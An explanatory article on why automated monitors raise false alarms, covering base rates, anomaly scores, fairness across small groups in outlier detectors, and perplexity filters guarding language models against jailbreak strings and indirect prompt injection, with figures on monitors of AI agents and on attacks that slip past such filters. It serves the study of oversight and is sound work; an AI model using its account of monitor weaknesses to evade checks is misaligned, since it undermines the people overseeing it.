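# When monitors mistake unusual but harmless behaviour for misbehaviour

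## How a monitor turns unusual behaviour into an alarm

A monitor is an automated system that scores behaviour and raises an alarm when the score crosses a fixed value, called the threshold. Banks use monitors to check card payments, social media companies to check posts, and universities to check student essays. AI companies use them to check the requests people send to a model and what the model does in response, because there is far too much activity for staff to read. OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand.

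A monitor usually measures something that often accompanies harm and is easier to compute, rather than harm itself, such as how rare the behaviour is, how predictable a text is, or how closely a case resembles known misconduct. Harmless behaviour can have the same features. A harmless case that the monitor flags is called a false positive, or false alarm. False alarms tend to fall more often on particular groups because some people's ordinary work is rarer or more predictable than other people's.

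### Thresholds and errors

A monitor can err by passing misbehaviour or by flagging harmless behaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check other models' work, defines a rate for each error. The miss rate is the share of misbehaving cases that the monitor passes as harmless. The false alarm rate, more often called the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags:

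false-positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

A group false-positive rate is the same fraction within one group of users, languages or task types.

Moving the threshold usually lowers one kind of error and raises the other, and so does adding a second check of flagged actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives figures for a monitor that checks a programming agent's actions before they run. A quick filter, told to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. A slower stage then reasoned through the flagged actions, which lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4%. But the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on a separate set of actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. These miss rates are rough because the set had only 52 actions. The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic's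 own employees, so the false-positive rate could differ for people who do other kinds of work.

Where harmless and harmful cases look alike, no engineering removes the errors altogether. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, proves this for the detection of AI-written text, and the argument carries over to other monitors. Suppose that a detector has the exact probability of every possible text x under human writing, P_H(x), and under AI writing, P_A(x), and that the two sources are equally common. The best rule is to pick the likelier source each time. That rule still fails whenever the less likely source produced the text, and its average error is

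½ × Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x)) = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no text in common. At a TV of 0.9, the ideal detector is wrong 5% of the time. No detector can do better without more evidence, such as a longer text.

### Base rates and precision

The false-positive rate describes what happens to cases already known to be harmless. Somebody who receives an alarm faces the reverse problem: the alarm is there, and the truth is unknown. The useful figure at that point is precision, the share of flagged cases that are real misbehaviour. It depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are real misbehaviour. With a base rate b, a detection rate d (the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches) and a false-positive rate f,

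precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When misbehaviour is rare, the harmless share of behaviour, 1 − b, is close to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate f can produce more false alarms than real ones.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works this through for computer break-ins. It imagines a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the monitor catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to about 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to around 2%, with about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson assumed these frequencies and did not measure them, but the arithmetic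 holds for any rare event.

How often a monitor's flags are right therefore depends on how common the misbehaviour is. Schnell considers a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. A flag is right 95% of the time if half of all essays come from AI, but only about 16% of the time if 1% do.

The base rate of misbehaviour by AI systems is uncertain, and it surely varies with the setting. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity in OpenAI's five months of monitoring. Many of these were deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 sessions. An alert rate is only a loose guide to the base rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that try to predict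 misconduct, assumes a much higher base rate of 8%. It requires a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, which it describes as lenient, but no model it evaluated met both requirements. By the formula above, a monitor that just meets them at that base rate has a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. If only one case in 1,000 were bad, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.03%.

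Many monitors report a score rather than just a flag, and the score can mislead. A calibrated score matches the frequency of misbehaviour among the cases that receive it, so 98 in 100 essays with a score of 98% came from AI. Schnell points out that the percentage a detector shows may instead be a percentile, a similarity measure, or the fraction of sentences that look machine-written. A score calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI essays may also not be calibrated in a classroom where AI essays are rare.

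### Rarity against a baseline

Security monitors have long compared each case with a baseline, the past behaviour that the monitor treats as normal. The comparison gives an anomaly score, which measures how far the case is from the baseline. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) count a change in behaviour as anomalous if it deviates from the baseline by more than a threshold the operator chooses, such as two standard deviations. Suppose an account sends an average of 100 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 20. With a threshold of two standard deviations, a day with 150 requests sets off the alarm because it is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, whether the owner is stealing data or working on a thesis.

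Other monitors look for a symbol or command that has never occurred before, familiar commands in a new order, or a sequence that occurs less often than a set frequency. Gates and Taylor deliberately write "baseline" instead of "normal", which is sensible because past activity may include misconduct that nobody caught, and the monitor will then not flag similar activity. The baseline also becomes outdated. When people start using a new tool, their harmless activity stays far from the baseline until somebody updates it.

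The method is attractive because nobody has to describe the misconduct beforehand. Axelsson says it could catch novel attacks, as well as abuses of legitimate access that are hard to write into rules. It also appeals to people who worry about AI systems escaping human control, since there are few confirmed examples of this to learn from. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists and favoured anomaly detection as the practical approach, which means setting a baseline, flagging deviations and investigating them. The specialists also described its record in cybersecurity as mixed, with signatures of known threats often working better. One sign they endorsed was over-thoroughness, where an AI system does far more than its task requires, although a system that is merely diligent could do the same.

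All of this assumes, as the computer scientist Dorothy Denning did in the 1987 paper that founded the field, that breaking into a system involves abnormal use of it, so abnormal use can reveal break-ins. Gates and Taylor distinguish three claims that are often made together: that attacks are anomalous, that attacks are rare, and that anomalous activity is malicious. The third reverses Denning's starting claim and does not follow from it, just as the fact that most fire engines are red does not make a red vehicle likely to be a fire engine.

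Suppose one session in 1,000 is bad, 90% of bad sessions look unusual, and only 1% of harmless sessions do. Denning's assumption then holds about as well as anyone could hope. Yet among 1,000,000 sessions, there are 900 unusual bad ones and 9,990 unusual harmless ones, so about 92% of the unusual sessions are harmless.

Unusual behaviour is still some evidence of misbehaviour. In this example, an unusual session is about 80 times as likely to be bad as a session picked at random, so it makes sense for a person to look at it first, but that isn't a good enough reason to punish anyone. Whether behaviour is malicious also depends on local rules, which anomaly scores don't include. Gates and Taylor note that a military site may forbid the peer-to-peer file sharing that a university regards as normal.

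### Predictability to a language model

With text, a monitor can ask how predictable the words are. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the tokens that actually occur had high probabilities, the text was predictable to that model. The usual measure is perplexity, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as the inverse of the probability of the whole text, normalised by its length:

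perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave a token, given the tokens before it. If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, the inverse is 64, and the fourth root of 64 is about 2.83. The text was roughly as hard to predict as one where the model chose among just under three equally likely tokens at every step. Without the root, every long text would look improbable just because of its length.

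Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third assigns the text a perplexity of 3, while a model that saw mostly red in training and gives red a probability of 0.8 assigns it a perplexity of 1.89. They also stress that training text should come from the right dialect, since African American English and Nigerian Pidgin contain words and patterns that are absent from other varieties of English. The perplexity of a person's writing therefore depends partly on whose writing the model learned from.

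Operators may treat either high or low perplexity as suspicious. Some attacks on AI models use strings that an automated search has generated to defeat a model's safeguards. These strings tend to be gibberish, which has high perplexity because a language model predicts it poorly. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore tests a filter that flags high perplexity, either across a whole prompt or in any one stretch of it. The filter caught all the machine-made attack strings in the test. Because it can also flag harmless prompts, the researchers ran it on ordinary instructions too.

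*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies the idea to emails that Google's AI model reads for a user and that may contain an attacker's hidden instructions. It sets the threshold to give a pre-chosen false-positive rate on a set of harmless emails. The paper warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and might cause many false positives. Someone whose mail is full of code may therefore get false alarms more often than the chosen rate.

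AI-text detectors, by contrast, flag text with low perplexity. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that the median perplexity of AI-written text was between 0.24 and 0.45 times that of human text. A detector built on this difference, using small older models such as GPT-2 for scoring, ranked a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one in roughly nine out of ten comparisons. But even with different medians, the two ranges can overlap considerably. Schnell lists people who write predictably: someone working in a second language with a narrower vocabulary, a scientist in a field with standard formulations, and a careful writer who removes anything odd. Both kinds of monitor can therefore flag harmless text, such as a page of equations sent to a prompt filter or a plain essay that a person wrote without AI.

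### Resemblance to known misconduct

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Its forerunner in computer security is signature detection, in which analysts decide beforehand what behaviour is undesirable and write patterns that identify it. A classifier is more flexible because it can give a high score to a case that matches no example exactly but shares features with the harmful ones. This allows it to catch variations on a known attack, but also leads it to flag harmless cases with the same features. Even a request that is ordinary within a profession can be flagged if it resembles the harmful examples.

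A language model can also act as a monitor by applying written rules. Anthropic's monitor for its programming agent has more than twenty default rules for what to block. To prevent the false alarms that its designers foresaw, it also lists exceptions for benign actions that match a rule, such as installing software packages that a project's own files already declare.

A rule that looks only at behaviour cannot separate every harmless case from misbehaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that employees run on company computers without permission. The researchers built a "behavioural twin", a harmless program that runs the same script as an agent, through the same command shell and with the same pattern of connections. Only the remote service differs. A rule based on behaviour alone must either flag both programs, giving a false positive on the twin, or flag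 neither and miss the agent. The paper's detector tells them apart by checking whether the remote address belongs to a language-model service. This check adds evidence about identity, which adjusting the threshold could not supply.

### A worked example with two groups

Whichever signal a monitor uses, its average error rate can hide differences between groups. Take again the 1,000,000 sessions of which 1,000 are bad, and a monitor that catches 90% of the bad ones. Suppose 95% of all sessions, and 95% of the bad ones, come from a common group of users, and the rest come from a rare group. The monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions in the common group and 10.5% in the rare one. Such a gap can arise because a small group contributes little to the baseline, so the group's ordinary behaviour is far from that baseline. The figures are invented to keep the sums simple.

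| | Common group | Rare group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bad sessions | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Bad sessions caught | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Harmless sessions | 949,050 | 49,950 | 999,000 |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| False alarms | 4,745 | 5,245 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 15.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The overall false-positive rate is 1%, and a developer who tests the monitor on all sessions together will see only that figure. It is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by size (0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5%). The rare group accounts for 5% of the sessions but 52.5% of the false alarms. If both groups had a 1% rate, the rare group would have had about 500 false alarms instead of 5,245.

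Precision also differs between the groups. About 15% of flags in the common group are correct, compared with less than 1%, or about one in 118, in the rare group. This difference comes entirely from the false-positive rate, because both groups misbehave in one session in 1,000 and the monitor catches misbehaviour equally well in both. Someone who treated every alarm as misbehaviour would conclude that the rare group misbehaves about 18 times as often as the common one. Using those alarms as labelled examples to train a classifier would carry the mistake into the next monitor.

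A person's chance of setting off a false alarm grows with the number of sessions. Someone in the rare group with 20 harmless sessions in a month has an 89% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about 10% for someone in the common group. These figures assume that sessions are independent. In practice, a person with an unusual job would probably set off the same alarm repeatedly, while a colleague with different habits might never set it off.

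### The costs of a false alarm

The least harmful false alarms cause only a short delay. When Anthropic's monitor wrongly blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal with a reason and usually finds another way with one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks the user, or ends the job if the agent is running without a user interface. A flag may also trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model handles the request and the user gets a weaker answer.

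False alarms wear down the people who deal with them. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, a false positive takes a security analyst a few minutes, but a notice that an employee must acknowledge interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. *AutoMonitor-Bench* notes that too many false alarms can overwhelm human overseers. Drawing on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, Axelsson thought most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false, and a real alarm may then go unanswered.

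A flag can also harm the person whose behaviour was flagged. An instructor may accuse a student of cheating because of an essay detector's score, as in Schnell's example of an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" on the screen. A platform may close an account over a flagged post or request. A payment company may freeze a trader's account, and the trader loses income until somebody reviews the case.

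## Outlier detectors and small groups

The worked example with two groups assumed a large gap between their false-positive rates. Biased labels could produce such a gap, but so can an outlier detector, a monitor that computes anomaly scores without labels for which past cases were harmful or which group a person belongs to.

### The penalty for being in a small group

Many outlier detectors estimate p(x), the probability density of a case with features x, and use −log p(x) as the anomaly score. Rarer cases then get higher scores. Suppose the baseline mixes two groups, A and B, which make up shares π_A and π_B of all cases:

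p(x) = π_A × p_A(x) + π_B × p_B(x)

Here p_A(x) is the density of x among members of A alone, and p_B(x) the density among members of B. Suppose also that the groups' behaviour does not overlap, so p_A(x) is zero wherever members of B appear. For a member of B the first term vanishes, which leaves

−log p(x) = −log π_B − log p_B(x)

The last term measures how unusual the case is within its own group. The term −log π_B depends only on the group's size and is added to every member's score, however typical that member is. With natural logarithms, −log 0.01 is about 4.61 and −log 0.99 is about 0.01, so a member of a 1% group scores about 4.6 units more than an equally typical member of the 99% group.

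Suppose each group's behaviour follows a bell curve of the same width along one feature. Then 4.6 units is enough to give the most ordinary member of the 1% group the same score as a member of the large group three standard deviations from that group's average. The table shows what happens if everybody is harmless and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of the large group.

| Small group's share of the baseline | Extra score | Share of the small group flagged |
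|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 5% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 13% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 39% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 100% |

The penalty shrinks if members of the large group sometimes behave like members of the small one, because this raises p(x) for that behaviour. It disappears if the features do not distinguish the groups at all. Members of a small group also get lower scores if they all behave alike, because their p_B(x) is high. If the group has half the large group's spread on each of seven independent features, its density is 2⁷ = 128 times as high, more than enough to offset a 1% share. A small group with varied habits is penalised for its variety as well as its size.

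"Small" here means small as a share of the baseline. *FAIROD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) distinguishes statistical minorities, the rare cases an outlier detector is built to find, from societal minorities, which are defined by traits such as race, sex or age. The two often coincide, but people who do their banking at four in the morning are a statistical minority that would not usually be called a societal one. Whether a societal minority is also a statistical one can depend on the baseline. According to *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025), American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 3% of the US population and 22% of Alaska's. By the formula above, the size term would be 3.5 units in a national baseline and 1.5 in an Alaskan one.

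In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) recall that in 2011 Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block users with uncommon names, on the presumption that the names were fake. They point out that such a rule could discriminate against Africans, because African first names vary so much. Audits may miss the groups most at risk. New York City's rules for auditing automated hiring tools, quoted in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

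### Neighbours, random cuts and reconstruction

Some detectors use distances instead of probabilities. The local outlier factor (LOF) finds the k cases nearest to a given case and defines the case's local density as the inverse of its average distance to them. It then divides the neighbours' average density by the case's own. A result near 1 is ordinary, and one well above 1 means the case lies in a sparser area than its neighbours.

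*Fair Outlier Detection* (P and Abraham, 2020) explains how group size affects this score. In its example, 75% of the people in a dataset are men, as might happen at a technical college, and the distance measure tends to place people of the same sex closer together. A woman has fewer people of her own sex nearby than a man does, so some of her k nearest neighbours are men, who are further away. This lowers her local density and raises her score, even if she is no more unusual than he is.

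LOF can also flag a small group too rarely. If the group forms a tight cluster far from everybody else, each member has close neighbours in equally dense surroundings, so the scores stay near 1. Ding and colleagues found a related effect in simulated data. They created two groups of 1,000 with equal rates of true outliers, then deleted up to 80% of one group at random. LOF flagged the shrunken group less often, because its ordinary members were now sparse too and its outliers no longer stood out from them. The larger group then had more false alarms.

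Another popular method, the isolation forest, had the opposite result on the same data. It cuts the data at random values of random features and gives a higher outlier score to cases that take fewer cuts to separate from the rest. Members of the shrunken group were spread thinly and easy to separate, so their false-positive rate rose and their precision fell.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then builds an approximate copy of the original from them. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the original and the copy. Training minimises the total error over the baseline. If one group supplies 99% of the cases, a slight improvement for its members lowers the total more than a large improvement for everybody else, so the network uses its limited capacity on the large group's patterns. In the simulation by Ding and colleagues, an autoencoder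 also flagged the shrunken group too often, though less so than the isolation forest.

Giving the network more capacity can help. *J-PLUS* (2026), a search for odd stars with an autoencoder, notes that high-capacity autoencoders can learn minority populations well and so flag them less. This is a drawback for astronomers, who want to find rare objects. It would be useful in a monitor of people, but a network that can rebuild almost anything may also rebuild misconduct so well that the monitor misses it. Data cleaning can also create a statistical minority. In the same search, a quality filter removed about 8% of the stars from the training data, mostly double stars, which made the detector more likely to flag the double stars that remained.

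### Causes other than size

Medical images are a good test of these ideas because diagnoses show which people are healthy. In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) trained 1,560 models on chest X-rays with no sign of disease. They varied the share of each sex, age group or race in the training data while keeping the total number of images fixed. As a group's share fell, its anomaly scores and false-positive rate rose. Detection performance for a group changed almost linearly with its share, so measurements at 0% and 100% were enough to predict the values between.

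Detectors did not perform equally well on groups with equal shares of the training images. In one dataset, with half the training images from each sex, men scored 0.71 and women 0.60 on a measure where 1 is perfect and a group's false alarms lower its score. Men's and women's scores were closest in that dataset when all the training images came from women, and in the other two when 70% or 80% did. Race was an exception, with no significant gap between Black and white patients when the shares were equal. Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups may be inherently harder for a detector to represent, though errors in the diagnostic labels could also contribute.

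Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six detectors on brain scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89. All six had higher false-positive rates for men than for women. They also had higher rates for older people than for younger ones, probably because brains change with age. The more accurate detectors generally had smaller gaps. Adding more healthy scans improved performance only modestly. Since women had the worse results on X-rays and men on brain scans, a developer cannot assume which group will get worse results from a new detector.

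*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (Livanos and Davidson, 2024) suggests that a group's size may not be the main cause of uneven flagging. Livanos and Davidson ran an autoencoder and one other detector on 63,233 pictures of faces with tags such as "beard" or "wearing hat". In over 70% of the 222 comparisons, the detector flagged people with a tag and people without it at rates within a factor of 1.2 of each other. The large gaps mostly depended on the combination of data and detector. In a set of celebrity photographs, the autoencoder flagged bearded people more than three times as often as people without beards, while the other detector's ratio was below 1.3. In a more varied set, both ratios were below 1.1.

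Livanos and Davidson compared four possible causes of unequal flagging. It correlated most strongly with how badly a network compressed a group's pictures and least with the group's size. The first correlation follows partly from the method, because the autoencoder's anomaly score itself measures bad compression. Still, the finding fits the formula, in which a varied group can score high whatever its size.

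Broad categories can hide many distinct populations. Ding and colleagues give "Asian" and "Hispanic" as examples. When they split one simulated group into many small clusters, LOF flagged more and more of its harmless members, although the group's total size stayed the same.

### Building equal flag rates into the detector

Shekhar and colleagues first showed the effect of group size in a simulation. They started with two groups of equal size and gradually made one smaller relative to the other. As they did, the smaller group's anomaly scores rose, and so did its flag rate relative to the larger group's.

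They then compared an ordinary autoencoder with their own detector, FairOD, on simulated points and four real datasets. The true outliers in the real data were high earners in a census, credit-card customers with overdue payments, abusive tweets, and advertisements among images on web pages. In the real datasets, the larger group was four times the size of the smaller one. Each table cell gives the share of the larger group flagged, then the share of the smaller group.

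| Data | Smaller group | Ordinary autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | Simulated | 2.6% / 12.8% | 5.0% / 5.0% |
| Census incomes | Women | 3.6% / 4.3% | 5.0% / 5.1% |
| Credit cards | Aged 25 or under | 4.5% / 6.4% | 4.7% / 6.6% |
| Tweets | African-American dialect | 3.7% / 10.2% | 4.9% / 5.3% |
| Web advertisements | Chosen at random | 2.9% / 3.2% | 5.0% / 5.0% |

The advertisements serve as a control because the researchers assigned those groups at random, so the features did not differ systematically between them. The ordinary detector flagged the groups at nearly equal rates, as the mixture formula predicts. In the real data, the widest gap in flagging rates was for tweets, where a language model had guessed each writer's dialect. FairOD nearly closed that gap but did not change the one for young credit-card customers.

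FairOD changes what the autoencoder minimises in training:

loss = α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × group correlation + γ × ranking loss

The group correlation is the absolute correlation between anomaly scores and group membership, so minimising it makes the groups' scores more similar. The ranking loss grows when FairOD ranks the members of each group differently from the ordinary detector, especially at the top. The weights α and γ set the balance. Without the ranking term, a detector could equalise flag rates by flagging members of one group at random, which Shekhar and colleagues call laziness. When they removed that term, FairOD did worse on tweets than the ordinary detector, flagging 3.3% of the larger group and 11.7% of the smaller. FairOD needs group labels only in training, so it can score a new person without knowing their group.

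Detection worsened only slightly on the real datasets, where no group's AUC fell by more than 0.005. AUC is the chance that a random true outlier scores higher than a random ordinary case. But on tweets, the ordinary detector was already only slightly better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Its AUC was 0.57 for the larger group and 0.55 for the smaller, so most of the dialect tweets it flagged were probably not abusive. The trade-off was larger on the simulated points, where average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, fell from 0.88 to 0.82 for the larger group and rose from 0.58 to 0.76 for the smaller.

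P and Abraham correct LOF instead, in a method called FairLOF. Where LOF over-flags the smaller groups, it shortens the distance from a case to its k-th neighbour:

corrected distance = distance × (1 − λ × W × D × V)

V is the fraction of the case's neighbours that belong to other groups, and D is the fraction of the dataset that belongs to the case's own group. W is larger the more plain LOF under-flags the largest group, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If LOF under-flags smaller groups, the method lengthens the distance instead. Because the formula multiplies by D, the correction is small for the smallest groups. At full strength and with W equal to 1, if all of a person's neighbours come from other groups, the method shortens the distance by 25% when the person's group makes up a quarter of the data, but by only 1% when it makes up a hundredth.

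On census data, FairLOF replaced about 28 of the 500 people whom LOF had flagged, which brought the flagged people's mix of race, sex, nationality and marital status about a third closer to the population's. Replacing about 56 brought the mix 40% or 55% closer, depending on the measure. On a small set of student records, the improvement stalled at 17% on one measure and 3% on the other. The researchers could not tell how much detection suffered, because they had no true labels and instead measured quality by agreement with LOF. FairLOF also uses each person's group to compute a score, which Shekhar and colleagues warn is unlawful in some settings, such as employment.

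Operators who combine several detectors can adjust how much each one counts. In *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021) choose weights that narrow the gap between groups' average scores while keeping the combined scores close to the originals, particularly for the highest-ranked cases. Another version narrows the gaps between the scores of similar individuals from different groups. Both versions improved fairness on eight public datasets, by the paper's own measures. But equal averages do not guarantee equal flag rates, because only scores above the threshold raise alarms. Reweighting also helps little if every detector over-flags the same group.

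*Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds a fairness term to training and reweights the parts of an ensemble. It tests the result on criminal-justice records by comparing the AUC for people above and below the age of 25. That comparison can miss the problem that group size causes. Adding 4.6 units to every score in a group leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the group's AUC stays the same while its false-positive rate rises sharply. Meissen and colleagues found that AUCs calculated separately for each group did not reveal the rise in false alarms on their X-rays.

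### When groups misbehave at different rates

Equal flag rates are a sensible aim if groups misbehave equally often. In the terms used earlier, a group with base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f has

flag rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f

If the base rate and detection rate are the same in both groups, equal flag rates imply equal false-positive rates. Shekhar and colleagues sampled their real data so that 5% of each group were true outliers, so their results don't show what FairOD does when base rates differ.

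Requiring a detector to flag two groups at the same rate can make it flag harmless people and miss offenders. Suppose a perfect detector can flag 100 of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom belong to a small group and the rest to a large one. If 98 members of the large group and two members of the small one have misbehaved, the detector flags exactly those 100 without the requirement. Equal flag rates require 90 flags in the large group and ten in the small one, so the detector misses eight offenders in the large group and flags eight harmless members of the small one. If the small group had 30 of the 100 offenders instead, the detector would miss 20 of them under the same rule and flag 20 harmless people in the large group.

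Ding and colleagues tested unequal base rates by deleting true outliers from one of their simulated groups. All four detectors, including FairOD, then had lower precision in that group because they flagged its members more often than its lower base rate warranted. FairOD had performed well when the groups differed only in size.

Researchers disagree about whether flagging groups at equal rates is fair even when their behaviour differs. P and Abraham argue that groups should share the inconvenience of being flagged in proportion to their size, because nobody chooses their sex or ethnicity. Ding and colleagues argue, in effect, that penalising groups at different rates can be appropriate when there is evidence that their base rates differ. This depends largely on the quality of the evidence, and they note that arrest records can overstate the risk posed by African Americans because of racial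 disparities in arrests. To get a better estimate of the base rates, people would have to check a random sample from each group, whether flagged or not.

The dispute matters less when misbehaviour is very rare and the monitor is imprecise, because nearly all flags are then false alarms. If a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, it flags 1.09% of cases from a group with a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%, and 1.18% from a group with twice that rate. If such a monitor flags one group ten times as often as another, a difference in false alarms is a far more likely explanation than a difference in conduct.

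### Deleting the group label

Removing race, sex or age from the data is a simpler remedy, but it may not work because other features can reveal the group, as a postcode may reveal race. P and Abraham name income and occupation as other likely proxies. The ordinary autoencoder in the FairOD tests never received the group label, yet it flagged dialect tweets almost three times as often as other tweets.

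Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, withheld age or income from survey and census data and then trained a self-organising map, which represents the data by a grid of typical cases. The distance from each person to the nearest typical case had a rank correlation of up to 0.85 with the withheld attribute. An outlier detector that used this distance as its anomaly score would therefore rank people largely by an attribute it had never received. The correlation depended on the method, and was at most 0.44 for autoencoders and the other techniques they tried.

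Developers can also remove the proxies, but this may discard information that detection needs. On the simulated points, Shekhar and colleagues tried a method that trains a network to hide group membership. It brought the flag rates fairly close, at 5.2% and 4.0%, but the smaller group's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.56, only slightly better than guessing. Deleting the label from the records altogether also prevents the operator from calculating a group's false-positive rate, so nobody can check whether the remedy worked.

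## Detectors of unusual prompts and unusual internal processing

The outlier detectors covered so far score people, stars and medical images. Operators can also use outlier detection on language models. A perplexity filter flags text in the prompt that the model predicts poorly. Mechanistic anomaly detection examines the model's internal computation and flags an answer that the model seems to have produced in an unfamiliar way. Both methods need examples of normal use, and both can flag harmless work that is missing from those examples.

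### Perplexity filters on ordinary instructions

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* gives an early measurement of these false alarms. It tested a filter that flagged prompts with high perplexity. The filter was meant to catch machine-made attack strings, so the researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and all of those requests passed. A second version split each prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flagged the prompt if any chunk's perplexity exceeded the highest value for a chunk in AdvBench.

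The researchers then ran both versions on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for comparing chatbots. They repeated the test using five language models to compute perplexity. The table shows the share of these harmless prompts that each filter flagged.

| Model | Whole prompt | Chunks of ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
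| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The researchers summarised this as about one prompt in ten and called dropping that many "untenable". They still thought the filter could be useful where a flag leads to further checks instead of a refusal.

The instructions were the same in every row, so a user's risk of a false alarm depended heavily on the model behind the filter. The chunk version flagged more than six times as many prompts with Guanaco as with ChatGLM. The choice of threshold probably explains much of the overall rate, because AdvBench requests are short and similar in form, and even the most surprising of them is a poor guide to how surprising a recipe, a spreadsheet formula or a list of surnames will be.

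Checking text in chunks also makes false alarms more likely for longer texts. If each 10-token chunk of harmless text has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a 20-token question sets off an alarm 2% of the time and a 1,000-token document 63% of the time.

### Code, web addresses and mathematics

An operator can set the threshold on harmless text instead. A Google DeepMind team did this with emails in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* and chose a false-positive rate of 1%, which it considered high. At that rate, an assistant that reads 50 harmless emails a day would raise a false alarm every two days on average. Even with a 1% false-positive rate, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with the filter in place.

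The perplexity filter did much better against the kind of attack that produces unreadable strings. With windows of 20 tokens, it caught 81% of these attacks without flagging any of the harmless emails, and about 90% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

The difficult cases are the code, web addresses and mathematics mentioned earlier, and the team warns that no single threshold or window size may suit every topic. If the overall false-positive rate is 1%, 2% of harmless emails contain code, and all the false alarms fall on those emails, the filter flags half of them.

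### Harmless prompts that are more surprising than attacks

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested what happens when harmless prompts are at least as surprising as attacks. They selected harmless prompts to match one, two or three times the perplexity of attack prompts that read fairly naturally. The harmless prompts came from a multilingual set of questions and a general set of instructions. Each condition had the same 724 attacks and between 765 and 790 harmless prompts.

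They compared a perplexity filter that uses 15-token windows with a detector of their own, which looks for a lasting change partway through a prompt. At each token, their detector measures the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It standardises this value against the entropies in the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model, which gives a number Z for each token. It then keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

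W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + Z_t)

A brief burst of odd text raises the total only for a while, but a long stretch of high entropy pushes it over the threshold.

| Perplexity of harmless prompts, relative to attacks | Perplexity filter: harmless flagged | Perplexity filter: attacks caught | Entropy detector: harmless flagged | Entropy detector: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 37% | 82% | 29% | 84% |
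| Double | 49% | 80% | 20% | 83% |
| Triple | 99% | 100% | 18% | 84% |

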